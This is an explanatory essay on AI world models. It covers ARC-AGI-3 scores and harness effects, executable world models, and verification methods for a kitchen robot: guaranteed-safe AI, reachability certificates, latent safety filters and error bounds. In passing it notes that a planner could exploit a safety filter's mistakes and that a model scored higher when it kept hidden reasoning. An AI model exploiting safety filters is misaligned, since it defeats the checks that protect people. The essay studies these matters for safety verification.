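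When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Rodionov describes some of the reasoning failures ARC Prize found in these two models. The models noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, mistook a game for a familiar one, or completed a level without learning anything that helped with the next. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

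In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

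| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect from preserving reasoning and compressing context with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

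Astra did much better when it could keep information that people can't read, but the difference in readability may not explain the improvement. The adapter also lets Astra keep more information, and much of what is hidden may be ordinary text that OpenAI doesn't show. A fairer test would let Astra keep the same amount of information in both harnesses, visible in one and hidden in the other.

Astra's notes also suggest that an opaque network can build a readable model when it needs one. In them, Astra recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact notation it invented for each game. One plan was to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2, and then shorten the first to 1. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with guards. It started with a program for navigation, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used a fourth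 to compare its predictions with what happened.

ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models, but they may leave out some of what Astra used to choose its actions. An engineer could check by changing a length or coordinate in the notes and seeing whether Astra's next move changes accordingly.

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra completed 96% of levels in fewer actions than the typical person, which undermines the idea that large networks always need more experience than people do. This comparison counts only the actions Astra took while learning a new game, not the enormous amount of data used to train it. ARC Prize also stresses that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike the real world. The games didn't test physical skills such as estimating the weight of a lidded mug or recovering from dropping one.

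### Do the best game-playing agents need a program?

Some agents must maintain a world model as code. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes one that writes a Python model of each game, tests it against past observations, simplifies it, and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58.12% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.5 without the agent scored 0.43%, but on a separate set of harder games and with fewer tools.

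Rodionov's later experiment tested which parts of the design helped. One version of the agent only had to describe the game's rules in text. Another also had to maintain a program, a third received regular instructions to simplify the program, and a fourth also had to check that it reproduced every recorded frame exactly. All four could run Python at any time. The table gives their scores on the public games.

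| Language model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Having to maintain a program helped in one setting, made almost no difference in another, and hurt in the two that used GPT-5.5. The version with checks always scored highest, but sometimes by less than a point. It also used roughly two to three times as many cost-weighted tokens as the text version. Switching to a better language model or allowing more reasoning often made a bigger difference than changing the form of the world model.

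A follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol produced the same ranking. At extra-high effort, the version with checks scored 99.0 and the text version scored 92.3. At maximum effort, the scores were 98.8 and 96.0, and both versions completed all 183 levels. The text version used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, so a strong enough language model can do very well on these games without maintaining a program.

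Rodionov acknowledges that the experiment has limits. Each version played each game only once per setting, and scores can vary a lot between attempts. On one game, the version with checks scored 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, although it had scored 100 with a weaker model. The advantage of the version with checks may also come partly from the templates and tools it received. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and they may have been in the training data of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were released later.

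The comparison mainly tests whether the model has to be executable. It doesn't test readable models against opaque ones, because a written description of the rules is also readable. The exact-frame checks are relevant to the claim that readable models discard information. In these games, a readable program can reproduce everything on the screen, but it couldn't do this for a camera image of a kitchen.

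Many of the highest-scoring agents on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* use executable models. Tycho, which can have a second agent build and test a program for planning, scored 100%. Retrodict, which requires its proposed rules to account for the recorded history before it takes more actions, scored 99.9%, and Rodionov's agent scored 99.0%. But DreamTeam, which also builds an executable world model, scored only 38.1% and cost $18,000 to run. These agents use different language models, so their ranking doesn't show how much the programs helped. The scores are also self-reported and cover only the public games.

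Readable models may also let one system pass what it has learned to another. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Bedi writes for the company that released the software used in the test. The manuals presumably covered the games Gemini was tested on, so the result may show only that Gemini can follow good instructions. Even so, a robot could use a similar manual to learn about an awkward cupboard door from another robot, whereas one network usually cannot use another's latent states.

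## Effects on verification

An engineer will want evidence that the robot won't break anything before letting it push mugs around a family's kitchen. Tests, statistics and proofs can all supply it, but the world model must meet different requirements for each.

### Tests, statistical guarantees and proofs

A test runs the robot or its world model in one situation and checks the result. The model only has to run, so an engineer can test a black box as easily as a readable program. A single failure, such as a broken glass, is enough to show that something is wrong, but passing tests show little about situations that differ from the ones tested. For example, if a robot safely pushes a hundred light mugs, an engineer still learns little about whether it can safely push heavy ones.

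A statistical guarantee puts an upper limit on how often something goes wrong. If 1% of a robot's shoves broke a glass, 300 in a row would all go well only about 5% of the time, so 300 safe shoves are good evidence that the rate is below 1%. This works even if the model is opaque, but the model has to stay the same after the trials, and later shoves have to resemble those in the trials.

A proof covers every case in the model, including cases nobody has tried. To check the proof, a program needs a transition function it can analyze and an exact definition of an accident.

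### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that combine a world model with a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of an accident.

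The world model can be a set of models or a probability distribution over them, so it can allow for a mug of unknown weight. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should *over-approximate* these effects, which means including some impossible outcomes to avoid missing any possible ones. It doesn't have to describe the whole kitchen. Leaving out the pattern on the counter does no harm, but leaving out the robot's elbow might, because the elbow could also knock over the glass.

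The system that proposes actions can remain opaque. A VLA could suggest a shove, and the verifier could check only the shove. Bengio's Scientist AI would guard another agent in a similar way, using estimated probabilities rather than proofs.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to this idea. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, with separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees in the applications strand.

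In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that new models kept exceeding his expectations, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to the tools. It also dropped a second round of funding for systems in which software controls physical processes, but let the first-round projects finish. By late 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director, and the agency was spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

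In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives a further reason for the change. The programme had aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does, but she now considers timely international agreement less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, still lists robots in human environments as a possible application.

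The change leaves ARIA's original idea largely untested on physical systems, though ARIA didn't cite any failure to verify them. Cybersecurity is also an easier place to start, because much of what a verifier needs to know about a program is in its code. Verifying the kitchen robot also requires a model of physical objects such as the mugs. Ammann cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which engineers formally verified. It then withstood sustained attacks by testers when it ran on real systems, including a helicopter.

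### Every place the mug could go

*Reachability analysis* computes every state a system could reach and checks whether any of them is unsafe. Suppose the glass now stands directly in the mug's path, 25 cm away, and the robot has to slide the mug at least 10 cm. If the robot may shove with any force, the analysis finds a state in which the glass is broken, because a hard shove sends an empty mug 80 cm. So the engineer restricts the robot to soft shoves, which it repeats until it has moved the mug at least 10 cm.

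A soft shove moves a mug 20/m² cm, where m runs from 1 (empty) to 2 (full), so the first shove moves it between 5 and 20 cm. If the mug has moved less than 10 cm, a second shove moves it the same distance again, for a total of less than 20 cm. Even a full mug reaches 10 cm on the second shove, so no mug gets a third. No mug moves more than 20 cm, so the glass is safe.

This argument relies on the link between a mug's weight and how far it has moved. A verifier that tracked only position would have to allow for a mug that moves 9.9 cm on the first shove and 20 cm on the second, which would hit the glass. No real mug could do that, since one that moves 9.9 cm is too heavy to move 20 cm. Over-approximation of this kind can make a verifier reject a safe plan, but never approve a dangerous one if the model is right.

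Listing every reachable state is impractical for complicated systems. The verifier can instead check a *certificate*, a condition that is true at the start, that every permitted action preserves, and that rules out an accident. Let p be the distance the mug has moved. The certificate here is

$$p = 0 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{20}{m^2} \le p \le 20$$

The first shove takes p from 0 to 20/m², which is at most 20. Before any later shove, p is at least 20/m² and below 10, so the new distance is at most 2p, which is below 20. This short proof covers every mug. In Ammann's plan, AI systems would do the hard work of finding certificates, some of which would be neural networks, and a small trusted program would check them.

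Both methods use variables for position and weight. In an opaque latent space, a verifier could in principle compute which lists of numbers might come next, but it would need either named variables or a classifier for unsafe states to identify which of them represent a broken glass. Peper and colleagues direct their objection about unreadable latent states at a method that verifies a controller together with a network that generates its camera images.

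### Safety filters in opaque latent spaces

A classifier can make some checks possible without a readable model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained one on camera images labeled as safe or as failures, such as a spill. For each latent state z, it outputs a score ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure. The researchers then trained another network to approximate a value V, using only the world model's predictions:

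$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(\hat f(z,a))\right\}$$

V is the lowest score the robot will reach even if it always takes the safest action. Suppose a mug is sliding toward the glass too fast for the robot to stop it. The classifier gives the current image a score of 3 because nothing has broken yet, but even the best action leads to a state with value −2. Then V = −2, so the current state is unsafe.

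A *safety filter* uses V to check each action before the robot takes it. If the predicted next state has a high enough value, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the safest known action.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, where they could compute the right answers exactly. The filter sorted states into safe and unsafe almost as well from images (F1 score of 0.984) as a similar filter did from the true state (0.987). From 250 starting points where a collision was avoidable, the image-based filter kept the car safe 240 times and the true-state filter 246 times.

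In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of successful runs from 64% to 80%. With a strict threshold, an alternative method reduced toppling to 22% of runs, but it left 70% of runs unfinished.

The researchers also had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills. A policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and three of those four lost only one sweet. The filter still worked on Skittles bags of other colors but failed on some M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognized the new bags but the transition function couldn't predict how they would move.

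These experiments show that a filter can prevent many accidents without a readable model. However, Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and V can all contain errors.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) examines a world model's predictions outside its training data. In one example, the training data didn't include a car entering a certain forbidden region. When a planned route led into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so a filter using these predictions could approve the route. To prevent this, the researchers trained several networks to predict the next latent state, measured how much the predictions differed, and treated large differences as a failure to avoid.

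In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack, the robot failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter also intervened much more often (38% compared with 7%), and 8% of attempts ended with neither success nor failure, up from 1%. Its statistical guarantee limits how often familiar situations set off the alarm, not how often the robot fails.

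Each of these filters enforces a fixed constraint, so a new constraint requires recomputing V. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a filter that takes an image of what to avoid as an extra input, so the user can change the constraint while the robot is running.

### A guarantee that overlooked a block

A filter can also come with a statistical limit on how often it misses hazardous actions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used *conformal calibration*, which works with any latent state. A classifier gives each proposed action a danger score. The researchers collected the scores of 598 actions known to be hazardous and set the filter to refuse any action that scored at least as high as the 11th lowest. If a new hazardous action comes from the same source as these, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the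 combined ranking. The chance that the filter allows it is then at most 11/599, or just under 2%.

In the simulation, a planner steered a ball through a maze with a block in a random position. The world model's encoder received images that showed the block. One filter used this model's latent state, and another used the latent state of a model also trained on safety labels. A third had its own encoder, trained only on safety labels. A fourth, built for comparison, received the ball's position and speed and the block's position.

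| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| True positions and speed | 25.9% | 74% | 3% |
| World model's latent state | 30.2% | 39% | 4% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 31.8% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16.1% | 72% | 7% |

The refusals come from recorded random actions. The last two columns come from runs with the planner, where the separate encoder used a slightly different classifier. The goal figures include only runs in which the ball could reach its goal.

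All three latent filters let through about 2% of hazards in the recorded data, as the theory predicts. But the filter on the ordinary world model let through 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 2.9% for the separate encoder's filter. The ordinary model's encoder had discarded the block, so the filter made the same decision for both scenes in each of 600 pairs that differed only in the block's position. The overall guarantee still held because the block caused only a small share of the hazards.

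Mootz and colleagues also developed a way to measure how many safe actions a filter must reject because of the latent state it uses. They group similar pairs of latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least this share of safe actions to catch every recorded hazard. Engineers can compute the overlap without knowing what any latent number means. It was 96–97% for the ordinary latent state and 44–46% for the separate encoder.

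Sixteen of the separate encoder's 20 numbers are image features with no stated meaning, yet its filter blocked fewer safe actions than the filter given the true positions. Readable inputs therefore don't guarantee a good filter if a small network still has to learn what counts as dangerous. But with the true positions, an engineer could skip the classifier and calculate collisions from geometry.

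The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the calibration data. A planner could exploit the filter's mistakes, as it can exploit a world model's. Mootz and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Their results come from one maze and one world model.

### Small errors over 500 steps

Suppose a model's error at each step is at most ε in *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real world give to any event. Now take a real sequence of H steps and replace the real steps with the model's one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of an accident by at most ε, so

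$$|P(\text{accident}) - \hat P(\text{accident})| \le H\varepsilon$$

A robot that makes ten predictions a second takes 500 steps in under a minute. With ε = 0.001, the bound over those steps is 0.5. If the model's predicted chance of an accident is zero, the real chance could still be as high as 50%, so the calculation can't certify that the robot is safe. A more careful version of the argument gives 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, which is also too high to be useful. The real risk can reach 39% if each step has a 0.1% chance of tipping the glass and the model leaves this out. A capable agent need not learn rare transitions like this one.

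A more accurate model lowers the bound. With ε = 0.000001, the bound is 0.0005, but someone has to show that ε is that small. Ruling out a single unmodeled event at that rate takes about three million trials in which the event never occurs, and the bound requires the same accuracy in every state the robot might reach.

Splitting the 500 steps into shorter horizons does not lower the total bound. The bound for each five-step stretch is 0.005, and the bounds for all hundred stretches add up to 0.5 again. Predicting whole shoves instead of tenths of a second reduces the number of steps. For a task with two shoves, the bound is 0.002, provided that the model is as accurate about a shove as it was about a tenth of a second.

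Total variation is also a harsh measure for physical quantities. If a model predicts that a mug will stop at exactly 20 cm and it stops at 20.1 cm, the error is 1, the largest possible. A conservative set avoids this. Suppose the model predicts only that a soft shove moves a mug a distance within 20% of 20/m² cm. An empty mug moves at most 24 cm on the first shove. A mug that moved less than 10 cm on the first shove moves less than 15 cm on the second, so it can't reach the glass at 25 cm. Some full mugs may need a third shove, but they stop well short of the glass. A wider margin makes the guarantee more believable but allows the robot to do less. With a margin of 25%, for example, an empty mug could reach the glass on the first shove, so the verifier would have to reject the rule.

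Proofs about latent states need margins too. Mootz and colleagues cite one for the error of the latent transition function and describe another, the *fiber defect*, for different real states that share a latent state. For example, the lidded mug has the same latent state whether it is full or empty, because a photo doesn't show its weight. After a soft shove, a full mug stops 20 cm short of the glass and an empty one 5 cm short. A proof that treats the mug as full has to subtract the 15 cm difference, which leaves a safe gap of 5 cm. If the shove sends every mug 44% farther, the full mug stops 17.8 cm short, but the difference grows to 21.6 cm, so the proof fails. Someone has to know the mugs' real weights to calculate this margin, even though the robot's model has no variable for weight.

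Monitoring during operation reduces the number of prediction errors that can cause harm, because the robot can stop when an observation contradicts its prediction. Sometimes stopping is too late to prevent the harm, such as when a glass is already falling. If the robot catches 99% of unpredicted events in time, and stopping is itself safe, the bound over 500 steps falls from 0.5 to 0.005.

### The objection that proofs concern only the model

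The proof about the mug assumes that m is at least 1, the counter is dry, the camera locates the mug correctly, and the glass stays where it is. If a child moves the glass 10 cm closer, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the kitchen. Perception errors, unmodeled events and people cause many of the problems in real kitchens, and a proof about sliding mugs simply assumes that these problems don't occur.

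Verification and safety researchers accept much of this objection. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, says that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, execution and later updates. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly computed V would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Ammann writes that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions.

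She responds by developing tools that help people inspect those assumptions, for example by finding hidden ones and showing edge cases. She also wants systems to check during operation whether observations still fit the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on over-approximation and on limiting the model to what the specification requires. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes that an agent keep improving a predictive model while building a symbolic one for proofs. The paper also cites work on measuring the error between the two models.

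These responses make the problem more manageable because the engineer only has to show that a list of assumptions holds, rather than that the robot is safe in every way. Some assumptions are easy to check with a scale that confirms the mug's weight or a sensor that detects a wet counter. Assumptions about people are much harder to check. If the model allowed for everything a child might do, including pushing the glass into the mug's path at the last moment, the verifier would reject every plan to shove the mug. A less cautious model has to make assumptions about how children behave, which cannot be proved mathematically.

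Writing the specification can be hard too. "The glass doesn't break" is precise, but a family may accept a small risk to a cheap glass and none to an heirloom. Ammann's plan includes research on how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks. It also raises the problem of showing a regulator that a proof applies to the version of the system in use.

### Finding errors, explaining accidents and updating the safety case

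Suppose the robot shoves the mug hard and breaks the glass anyway. Its readable log shows an estimated weight of m = 2 and a predicted slide of 20 cm. The engineer weighs the mug and finds that m = 1. With that value, the rule for sliding correctly predicts 80 cm, so the error was in the weight estimate. If the log had shown m = 1 and a predicted slide of 20 cm, the rule would be at fault. If the predicted slide had been 80 cm, the planner or its safety specification would be at fault. When different companies supply these parts, the log would help determine which one is responsible. But the labels in a log can be wrong, as reasoning shortcuts in neurosymbolic models show, so the engineer still has to weigh the mug.

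With an opaque model, the engineer can replay the recorded images and see that the filter gave the shove a safe value. To find out why, the engineer needs probes or experiments, such as repeating the prediction with a different mug in the image. These experiments can work well. Mootz and colleagues did not need to interpret any latent numbers to discover that an encoder ignored the block, but they had to think of moving it. A verifier that rejects a readable model can return a counterexample, such as a mug with m = 0.8 that slides 31 cm. A counterexample from a latent space is a list of numbers that may not match any real scene.

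Readable models are also easier to update, and so is the *safety case*, the documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the family buys heavier mugs, with m up to 3. The certificate for the soft-shove rule only requires m to be at least 1, so it already covers them, though the robot will need more shoves. If m is below 1, the certificate no longer holds, and the engineer can see that the rule has to change.

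An opaque model may need new recordings and more training to handle heavier mugs. Mootz and colleagues prove their guarantee only for an encoder and classifier that stay fixed from before calibration, so retraining either one requires calibrating again with new hazards. A 2% limit requires at least 49 hazards. Collecting them is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot it could mean dozens of broken glasses or near misses. A separate safety encoder reduces this work because engineers can retrain the world model without changing the filter. However, the retrained model may lead the planner to propose different actions, and the old calibration may then no longer apply.
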